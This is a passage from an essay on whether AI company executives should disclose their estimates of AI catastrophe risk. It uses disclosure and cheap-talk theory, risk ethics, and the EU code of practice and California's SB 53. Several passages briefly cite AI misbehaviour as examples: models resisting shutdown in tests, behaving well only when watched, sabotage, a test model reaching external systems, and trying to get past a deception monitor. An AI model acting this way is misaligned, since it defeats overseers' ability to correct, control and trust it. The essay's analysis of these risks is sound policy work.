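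Senders reported their secret number more than 90% of the time when it was a 4 or 5, but only 44.5% of the time when it was a 2. When the experimenters gave no feedback, receivers who heard nothing guessed about 2.3 on average, so senders gained by hiding a 2. People's behaviour eventually matched the theory only in sessions where they switched roles and learned the secret number after every round. Nobody reveals an executive's private estimate after an interview, so the public gets no such feedback, and most people are likely to interpret a refusal too kindly.

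Giving a number may also hurt the executive who gives it, and *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes that unravelling stops early when disclosure has a downside. Suppose listeners assume that every silent executive holds a p(doom) of 10%, and that publishing any number, even 1%, produces a headline that hurts an executive as much as another ten points of perceived risk. For an executive who holds 1%, speaking is then as damaging as being thought to hold 11%, which is worse than the 10% assumed of them if they stay silent, so they say nothing and the unravelling never starts.

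An executive may also worry about next year's interview. Jin and colleagues cite a theory that firms sometimes withhold good news because publishing it now would make people suspicious if they later stopped. An executive who says 5% this year will find it hard to refuse to answer next year if the estimate has risen to 20%.

Some executives may want to seem worried, and Anthropic's critics accuse it of exaggerating the danger. Among such executives, those who hold 25% would speak first, then those who hold 5%, and listeners would conclude that the silent ones hold 1%. Listeners therefore can't interpret a refusal without knowing which impression the speaker wants to make. Executives themselves may not know which impression would serve them best, since investors and safety researchers want to hear different things. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how uncertainty about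 an audience's preferences can lead firms to say nothing.

### "I have no number"

The most important exception is that some executives may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep their earnings forecasts private even when publishing them would not affect what the company earns. One of his answers was that outsiders don't know whether a silent manager has a forecast.

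Suppose that half of all executives truly have no p(doom). Take six of them, of whom three have no estimate and the others hold 1%, 5% and 25%. If listeners know nothing else about the danger, they will treat an executive with no estimate as if they held the average, about 10.3%. Those who hold 1% and 5% still gain by speaking. That leaves four silent executives, so listeners will assume

(3 × 10.3% + 25%) / 4 = 14%.

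Staying silent now makes the executive who holds 25% seem 11 points less worried than they are. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) explains that investors value a silent company in much the same way, weighing the chance that managers know nothing against the chance that they are hiding bad news. Silence hides an executive's estimate better when more executives really have none. If only one in ten had no estimate, listeners would take silence to mean about 21%.

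Saying "I don't have a number" therefore protects the speaker whether or not it is true. It is slightly unfair to people who mean it, because listeners assign them 14% when 10.3% would be fair. They can't correct this, because nobody can prove to an interviewer that they have no estimate. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same obstacle in several models, in which unravelling fails because people can't prove that they lack evidence.

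A true "I don't have a number" can also be strategic. According to Jin and colleagues, some sellers may avoid collecting data on their product's quality so that nobody can later demand it. A chief executive could likewise avoid asking staff for an estimate. The answer would be honest, but it would mainly reflect the executive's preference not to know, rather than the limits of what anyone could know.

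### Numbers that nobody can check

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that people can withhold information but can't lie about it. That assumption is reasonable for a restaurant with a hygiene certificate, but nobody can inspect a belief. An executive who privately puts the risk at 25% can say 1%, so a low public estimate doesn't prove that the executive thinks the risk is low.

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when no one can verify it and the speaker loses nothing by making it. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a firm asks job applicants how good they are. They all say they are good, so the firm learns nothing. If the applicants and the firm wanted exactly the same thing, the firm could believe them.

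Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases between those extremes. They found that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still communicate credibly, but only by saying which of several broad bands the truth lies in. The bands can be finer when their interests are closer.

Suppose an executive's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 40%, and the executive wants listeners to believe a figure five points below their real estimate. If listeners trusted exact numbers, an executive whose estimate was 28% would say 23%. Listeners who understood this would add the five points back, so the executive would have to understate by more, and listeners could no longer learn the executive's estimate from an exact number.

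Two vague messages can still be credible, though. Suppose "low" means below 30% and "high" means above 30%. Listeners assume the average of the band they hear, which is 15% for "low" and 35% for "high". An executive whose estimate is 28% wants them to believe 23%. Since 15% is closer to 23% than 35% is, the executive truthfully says "low". An executive whose estimate is 32% wants them to believe 27%, which is closer to 35%, so that executive truthfully says "high".

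Listeners could believe finer distinctions if the executive's interests were closer to their own. Up to four messages could be credible if the executive wanted to seem only one point less worried, but none could be if the executive wanted to seem ten points less worried.

In this example, "low" covers a range three times as wide as "high". When a speaker wants to seem unworried, a reassuring answer is much weaker evidence than an alarming one. If Altman wants to seem unworried, listeners should learn little from "very low" and would learn little more from "0.5%". If a speaker gains from seeming worried, alarming answers deserve less trust.

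This is a problem for anyone who thinks that giving numbers would make executives transparent. But executives who lie about p(doom) risk being found out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theories assume either that speakers can't lie or that they can say anything, and it studies what happens when lying carries a penalty. An executive caught lying might face a lawsuit, a colleague's resignation letter or the loss of staff who feel deceived. The risk is greatest for specific statements. An email that mentions 25% would embarrass an executive who had told the public 1%, but not one who had said "non-zero". Even a range as wide as 1% to 10% would expose the executive to that embarrassment. The main advantage of a hedged estimate over "non-zero" is therefore that the speaker has more to lose if it is false, rather than that listeners can trust it today.

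### In defence of vagueness

An executive may have no stable estimate. If they put the risk at 5% after a good week of safety tests and 20% after a bad one, giving either figure alone would mislead people. They could say that their estimate moves between the two, but some executives may not have even a stable range.

Critics of Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" estimate also worry that giving a number makes the speaker seem more authoritative. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people without technical training will assume a figure from Anthropic's head of alignment science is an expert estimate. An executive who says "I don't know" at least doesn't create that impression. But the objection also applies to calling the risk "very low", since the speaker's position gives that description just as much authority.

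A number can also draw attention away from the reasons for it. Hubinger's post included the news that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which outsiders can investigate and the company can try to fix. Shendruk quotes the post at the start of her article but stops just before that sentence, writing, "It's that 10% that I want to talk about." Although she is criticising the number, it still displaced the more useful part of the warning.

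So a refusal with an explanation can be better than a bare figure. Compare "10%" with this answer:

> "I can't give you a probability. I'm most worried that we can't tell whether our models behave well only because they detect that we're watching. I don't think we should train the next generation until we solve that."

A listener can't calculate anything from this, but unlike someone who hears only "10%", they can follow up by asking the company next year whether it has solved the problem and whether it trained the next model anyway.

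Hassabis gave a partial explanation on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He stressed the uncertainty and said there should probably be ten times as much research on the risks. He also considered misuse by people and loss of control over AI equally important, though on different timescales. His whole answer is far more useful than "non-zero" alone. But his reasons don't rule out giving a rough upper limit, and adding one would make the example above even better.

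### Telling sincere vagueness from strategic vagueness

Executives who have an estimate will find it harder to claim "I have no number" if outsiders can sometimes find out who has one. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that companies withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the company has received information.

The earlier example works the same way. Suppose an executive's estimate is 15%. Listeners assume an estimate of 14% for anyone who stays silent, so the executive says nothing. Now suppose outsiders discover half of the executives who are hiding an estimate. Listeners infer that those executives are hiding high estimates, and assume 25% for them. They assume about 12% for the other silent executives, who are now more likely to have no estimate to hide. If the executive with the 15% estimate stays silent, listeners are equally likely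 to assume 25% or 12%, which averages about 19%, so the executive would do better to disclose the estimate.

Punishing nondisclosure may be less effective than detecting it. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, considers sellers who must compensate buyers for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. As the damages rise, sellers disclose their estimates less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. This may not apply to AI, since nobody could compensate the public for extinction.

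Four tests could help outsiders detect whether an executive who refuses to give a number is hiding an estimate. Outsiders also need to apply the tests to executives who give numbers, because an executive can choose a number strategically.

Someone who refuses to give a p(doom) to avoid false precision should be equally careful about other uncertain questions, but Hassabis is not. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an account of his Wall Street Journal interview, reports that he now expects AGI in two to three years, after saying three to five at the start of 2026 and five to ten before that. He can base those dates partly on what he sees in his own laboratory. His prediction that AI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster, has a less obvious basis. He made it in 2025 and repeated it in June 2026 at an event that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026)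 co-hosted. He plainly offers it as a rough guess, and he could do the same for catastrophe.

He may also have a motive for not giving a number. 程 quotes him as saying that it is completely wrong to regulate something people don't yet understand, and supporters of new laws would surely use a high number from him. But he could have a motive to hide an estimate without having an estimate, as many people do.

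Altman does better on this test. He told a German newspaper in 2025 that he would be "very surprised" if there were no extraordinarily capable models by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). That forecast has a date but no probability, so he describes good and bad outcomes in the same kind of language. Lila Ibrahim is the most consistent of the three because she distrusts optimistic forecasts as well as p(doom). Amodei and Elon Musk are also consistent, but they readily give figures and dates for both. This shows that they are comfortable with numbers, but it doesn't show that they believe the ones they give.

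The Bay of Pigs invasion showed that the odds people hold privately can differ from the phrases they use with others. Jacob Coxon's claim that executives soften their language suggests a similar gap at AI companies. Since he names nobody, his claim counts no more against Altman's "very low" than against Amodei's 25%, which could also be softened. Outsiders would need emails or testimony to compare a particular executive's private and public estimates.

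Altman told Shontell that he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop AI development. OpenAI must then have some idea of what would make him do so. If its internal plans define that point by safety test results, they are consistent with his statement that he doesn't know how anyone could estimate the risk, but if they use a probability of catastrophe, the statement becomes hard to believe. Internal plans could also embarrass an executive who gives numbers. If Anthropic's planners worked with 3%, people would have reason to suspect that Amodei's 25% was for show.

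Any journalist can apply this test by asking whether the risk is above one in 1,000, or whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks every p(doom) is a wild guess, but Scribner reports that he calls catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who puts the chance of nuclear war at 5% can infer that LeCun probably puts AI catastrophe well below 5%, if he thinks nuclear war is about as likely as they do.

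Jason Wolfe of OpenAI also gave no probability, but he still made his concern clear. According to Zeteo, he called the current pace "frankly terrifying". Nobody who thought the risk was one in a million would write that, and Wolfe had little to gain from criticising the pace of the industry that employs him.

Amodei gives an upper and a lower figure. Hassabis gives a vague lower limit, "non-negligible", and no upper one. Altman refused to give TMZ's reporter even a range, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that he once called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If he still thinks so and also thinks the risk is "very low", he must think every other existential threat is even less likely, and an interviewer could ask him whether he does. Musk gives 10% to 20% without defining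 it, so he needs follow-up questions as much as the executives who avoid numbers.

This test is the most useful of the four because a sincere person can usually answer some of the questions without inventing anything. Keynes thought that people can't always rank two probabilities, so an honest executive might be unable to compare AI with nuclear war. But an executive who pays hundreds of people to make AI safe would be much harder to believe if they couldn't say whether AI is more likely than an asteroid to end civilization this century.

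## If the estimate means something, do executives owe it to the public?

People don't owe each other everything that would be informative. A pollster's private guess about an election would interest millions of voters, but hardly anyone thinks the pollster owes it to them. The owner of a dam is in a different position when people downstream ask how likely it is to burst. The owner chose to store the water above them, has the inspection records, and answers to a government that could order the dam drained.

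An AI executive is more like the dam owner than the pollster. The executive's company exposes other people to danger, knows more about it than they do, and operates under laws that those people can change through their representatives. Each of these facts gives the public some claim to information, though not necessarily to a percentage.

### Imposing a risk on people who can't refuse it

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a prima facie right, one that can be overridden, not to be put at risk by others. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004), he asks what could override it. An absolute right would forbid driving, because every driver slightly raises other people's chance of dying. Requiring everyone's actual consent would have the same problem, because any resident could veto all driving in town, and any driver could veto the residents' coal fires.

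Hansson reaches his answer by revising simpler rules. One would allow a risk whenever the total benefits outweigh it, but this lets a factory endanger its neighbours so that people elsewhere can prosper. Another would allow a risk only if the exposed person gains more than they lose, but this would forbid ordinary driving, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip to the shops. People do gain from a system in which they accept the risks of each other's driving and factories. But such a system could still put nearly all the danger on one class of workers and leave them only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore allows someone to expose a person to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

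Supporters of AI can argue that it meets this condition, because new medicines and cheaper goods would help nearly everyone. But whether the bargain is good for a particular person depends on the size of the risk. Suppose an executive would accept up to a 5% chance of dying for the benefits they expect from AI, while a farmer would accept only up to 0.5% for the benefits they expect. If the actual risk is 2%, the bargain is good for the executive but bad for the farmer. The farmer needs to know whether the risk is nearer 0.1% or 2% to decide whether to object, and "very low" could describe either.

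Hansson's rule also changes what a company has to justify. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Even if that is right, Hansson rejects tests that compare only total costs and benefits. On his view, Anthropic would also have to explain why people who gain little from AI should share the danger.

The farmer needs information about the danger, but test results or an independent assessment might serve better than an executive's probability estimate. Hansson also doubts that people should assign a probability to everything, because nobody could keep track of so many. He thinks a cruder attitude, such as "It is possible that this may happen", is often more useful. Demis Hassabis's description of the risk as "non-zero" is close to that attitude.

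But Hansson also thinks the right attitude depends on the stakes. He imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying that he knows it isn't loaded. If somebody then pointed it at his head and asked if they could pull the trigger, he would refuse, and he could reasonably explain the refusal in terms of probability. An executive may likewise plan next year's budget on the assumption that AI won't kill everyone, but that doesn't justify answering only "it's possible" when the people at risk ask how likely it is.

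### What the company knows and what the public decides

A surgeon planning an operation that nobody has ever performed has no death rate to report. The patient would still want to hear, "I'm guessing, but I think one patient in ten would die." A surgeon who believed this and mentioned only "some risk" would have wronged the patient, even though the estimate was a guess. Members of the public can't individually refuse to live in a world with powerful AI, as a patient can refuse an operation, but they can ask their representatives to restrict it. They need information to decide whether to do that.

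In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share their knowledge of the risks. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed, cites this complaint. Because the complaint is about knowledge, it supports disclosing evidence such as test results more directly than it supports disclosing a p(doom), which is a hunch about the next decade.

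Test results should carry more weight than an executive's beliefs. If a model resists shutdown in 3% of tests, the company should publish the 3%. One could object that its chief executive's feelings about the result aren't evidence and so add nothing. But somebody has to judge what the 3% means for much more capable systems, because the test doesn't settle that. Suppose a company publishes reassuring results while its chief executive privately puts the risk at 20%. Either the executive knows something the company hasn't published, or the worry concerns something the tests don't cover. Disclosing the estimate wouldn't prove either, but it would give outsiders a reason to ask.

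Narayanan and Kapoor object that governments should justify restrictions with reasons others can check. By that standard, a legislature shouldn't ban a training run merely because Dario Amodei says 25%, or allow one merely because Sam Altman says "very low". But it can ask both men for their reasons, and it doesn't have to wait for proof before acting. Hansson points out that evidence that a chemical is harmful may be too weak to include in a textbook and still strong enough to justify changing how a factory uses it. But he means data that scientists have assessed, so a percentage with no data behind it wouldn't qualify.

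An executive who tries to influence the law has a stronger duty to answer when asked for an estimate. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do, and it supports a California bill on independent safety assessments. How strict such rules should be depends partly on how large the danger is. If an executive relies on a private estimate when advising legislators, it is probably meaningful enough to share with them.

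### The case for candour

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares urges people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often". The institute, where Soares works, is a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. He is writing mainly for people in AI policy, whom he accuses of cowardice, rather than for executives.

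Much of Soares's argument is that candour works. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest thing the other guests would say was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years, was a far greater worry. Soares also asked seven national security professionals to endorse the blunt book he wrote on the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement.

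This is encouraging for people who fear ridicule, but it is weak evidence about the public. Most of the elected officials and AI workers he approached declined to comment. Soares admits that the failure of SB 1047 is also weak evidence, because it fits two theories. He thinks the bill failed partly because its supporters played down extinction, while a friend who helped draft it thinks a slightly milder bill might have passed.

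He thinks the bill failed because it more or less asked companies for annual safety reports, which looked "fishy" to politicians, since people who truly expected everyone to die would ask for more. Some politicians concluded that AI regulation was a way to protect established companies from competitors. An executive who wants strict rules but won't say how dangerous AI is invites the same suspicion. If an executive gives a p(doom) of 25% but asks only for reports, people have reason to doubt the estimate.

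None of this shows that executives owe anyone an estimate, since people don't always have a duty to follow good advice. The AI company Conjecture makes a moral accusation in the title of its essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. That accusation would fit an executive who believes the risk is 20% and calls it negligible, but not one who openly declines to answer. The case for a duty to answer also needs the argument about people who bear a risk they didn't choose.

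Soares also illustrates a danger of candour. He suggests answering dismissive people by asking what they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers don't. That is a fair reply to somebody who thinks the whole subject is silly, but in a dispute over whether the risk is 2% or 25%, it gives a chief executive's guess an authority that their work doesn't justify.

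More estimates would be better than none, because listeners could compare them. A single estimate of 25% can sound like a finding, but if three executives with similar access to unreleased models say 25%, 5% and 0.5%, listeners can see that none of them has measured anything. If two of the three stay silent, the remaining estimate has too much influence.

If a law compelled executives to give a p(doom), and a high answer brought tighter regulation, they would have a reason to give a low one. Even sincere low estimates would then mean less. This is a good argument against a legal duty to publish a number, but it does little to weaken the case for a moral duty to answer sincerely, since nobody can fulfil that duty by lying.

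### Four things an executive could disclose

An executive who accepts a duty to inform the public still has to decide what to say. The table compares four options against the three criticisms of p(doom) estimates.

| What the executive discloses | Is it unreliable? | Is it arbitrary? | Is it misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single number, such as "10%" | Nobody can check it | Yes, if 3% or 25% would fit the evidence equally well | Often, because it sounds like a measurement |
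| A hedged range, such as "3% to 25% by the end of 2036" | Nobody can check it, but it claims less | Less so, though the executive still has to choose the ends | Less so, if people repeat the whole answer |
| Conditional estimates, such as "12% without a pause and 6% with one" | Nobody can check the estimate for a course that nobody takes | Less so, if the executive can explain the difference | Less so about what people can change, but the condition is easy to misread |
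| Evidence, with the level at which the company would stop | Others can check the evidence, though tests can miss dangers | The evidence isn't, but the stopping level is a choice that needs a defence | It can suggest that a model below the level is safe |

As with any uncertain forecast, a range is nearly always better than a single number. The choice between a range and conditional estimates is less obvious, because conditional estimates are more useful but harder to give correctly.

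Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems will soon start behaving in frightening ways. If they do, the risk of catastrophe is 40% without a pause in development and 20% with one. If they don't, it is 5% without a pause and 2.5% with one. A pause halves the risk either way. But suppose governments will pause development if the systems behave frighteningly, and not otherwise. An executive could then correctly say that catastrophe is 20% likely if there's a pause and 5% likely if there isn't. A pause would seem to quadruple the risk, because it would happen only if AI systems were already behaving in frightening ways.

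To avoid this, an interviewer should ask how likely catastrophe would be if governments imposed a pause next month, whatever the systems were doing. The answer would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2.5%, or 6%. Without any pause, it would be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, or 12%. A legislator can compare these two figures to see what the executive thinks a pause would achieve.

Executives may also find it easier to defend an estimate of how much a policy would change the risk than an estimate of the risk itself. An executive who could defend any figure from 3% to 30% might still have good reason to believe that a pause would halve the risk, perhaps because researchers need the time to finish a particular method for detecting hidden aims. The pause would then remove between 1.5 and 15 percentage points of risk. If its downsides were as bad as one percentage point of risk, it would be worthwhile anywhere in that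 range. Without such a reason, the claim that a pause would halve the risk is as arbitrary as an estimate of 10%.

Readers sometimes need a starting figure as well as a comparison to judge how much a risk matters. Anthropic prioritizes forms of sabotage by AI models that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and gives a 50% proportional increase as an example. That increase would add one percentage point if the likelihood was 2% to begin with, but ten if it was 20%.

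Evidence combined with a stopping level holds up best against the three charges, mainly because other people can examine the evidence. The public also learns from a stopping level how much danger the company will tolerate, which it can't learn from a p(doom). Two executives could both put the risk at 5% even if one would stop at 6% and the other at 30%.

Companies usually base their stopping levels on what a model can do, not on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" capability during development requires safeguards even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. Outsiders with access could check whether a model has reached either level, but they couldn't check whether OpenAI had reduced the risk "sufficiently"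 unless it told them how much risk it accepts. OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, decide whether the reduction is sufficient and can overrule the company's internal safety advisers.

A company can also change its rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules, which it admitted were out of date, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during testing. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, but it did so while replacing the rules the public could have used to predict a pause. A disclosed stopping level is much more useful to the public if the company also has to announce and explain any change to it.

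### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring a probability. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each "systemic risk" from a model. They may give these estimates in words, so a company could satisfy this part of the code with a phrase as vague as Altman's. The code's examples include "probability: unlikely" alongside percentage ranges.

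The code has stricter requirements for reasons. Before putting a model on the market, companies have to send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. They also have to include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including how accurate similar assessments have been. They estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next tier of risk and explain their assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

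The last requirement in effect calls for a hedged forecast of a one-off event. It evidently rests on the assumption that such forecasts can be meaningful despite their uncertainty. But companies can later check a forecast of a model's capabilities against the model itself, which they can't do with a forecast of extinction.

California's *SB 53* (2025) deals more with publishing information than with probabilities. It requires large developers to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but the state's public records law doesn't cover these summaries. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously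 injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires executives to disclose what they personally believe. Both apply to companies and mostly concern the risks from a company's own models, whereas a p(doom) usually covers the risks from everyone's models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets both sets of rules. It also focuses on the company's own models, covering those it has released and, in some cases, those it uses internally.

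SB 53 could still make an executive's beliefs relevant in one situation. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive, speaking for the company, calls the risk from its models negligible while privately putting it at 20%. If the state sued, an email giving the 20% figure would be strong evidence that the statement wasn't made in good faith. Calling the risk "non-zero" would be much harder to challenge, because it is true. A remark about AI in general might not count as a statement about the company's models.

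The exemption also weakens one excuse for staying silent. An executive who gives a sincere range, explains the reasoning and calls it a personal judgment has a good case that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, even if the range turns out to be badly wrong.

Enforcement is likely to be weak. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators lowered that maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California Assembly analysis. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill, unlike the final law, would have made large developers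 hire an independent auditor every year from 2030.

The law does more for employees who think their company is dangerous. Developers may not punish staff responsible for managing the most serious risks for telling the authorities about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also let those employees report such dangers anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports at least once a quarter with all officers and directors except those a report accuses. These reports will make it harder for a chief executive to claim not to know what the safety staff fear.

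### Substitutes for a personal number

If the public needs information about the danger rather than about one executive, institutions may provide it better. Anthropic tried to do this in its *Risk Report*. It rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that they would help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from new kinds of weapons "low", but with substantial uncertainty. For each rating, the company described the threat, its models' abilities and its precautions, so readers could look for mistakes.

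These ratings sound far more reassuring than the 25% given by Anthropic's chief executive, but they don't contradict him. They describe the danger from Anthropic's models in February 2026, while he was talking about how AI as a whole will turn out. The report also separates the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. People who give a p(doom) rarely make that distinction. But neither risk includes the danger from much more capable future systems, which is what most people who ask for a p(doom) want to know about.

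A company could report on the risk from future systems by polling its staff. It would ask everyone for the probability of the same outcome by the same date, collect the answers anonymously before people discussed them, and publish the spread along with the main reasons. Suppose the median answer was 4% across the company, 12% on the safety team and 1% among senior managers. The board and the public would then know to ask why the people closest to the safety work were the most worried, although the poll wouldn't show which group was right. With hundreds of answers, no single employee could change the median much, so employees would have little to gain from lying.

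An independent body could ask employees at several companies the same questions, which would make it harder for any company to choose a flattering definition of catastrophe. These polls would share some of p(doom)'s faults, since hundreds of employees can all make the same mistake and people who join AI companies aren't typical of the public. They also wouldn't show what the chief executive thinks, so they would be a poor guide to what the company will do.

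Outside audits would add evidence to executives' opinions. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Three stood out as effective and technically feasible: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. The experts were judging how to make AI safer rather than how to inform the public, but audits could also inform the public if the auditors published their findings.

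Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should have safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments, before it trains or deploys a model. These could give outsiders something more structured to examine. Critics can identify specific flaws in a safety case, which they can't do with a bare "10%". If the case relies on a monitor that catches a model's attempts to deceive people, for example, an evaluator can try to get past the monitor.

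But a safety case covers only one system, and small risks add up. Suppose every safety case is sound, and each model still has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a company released 50 such models, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. If five companies did the same, it would be about 22%. Even if every safety case were accurate, the public might not be told the total risk.
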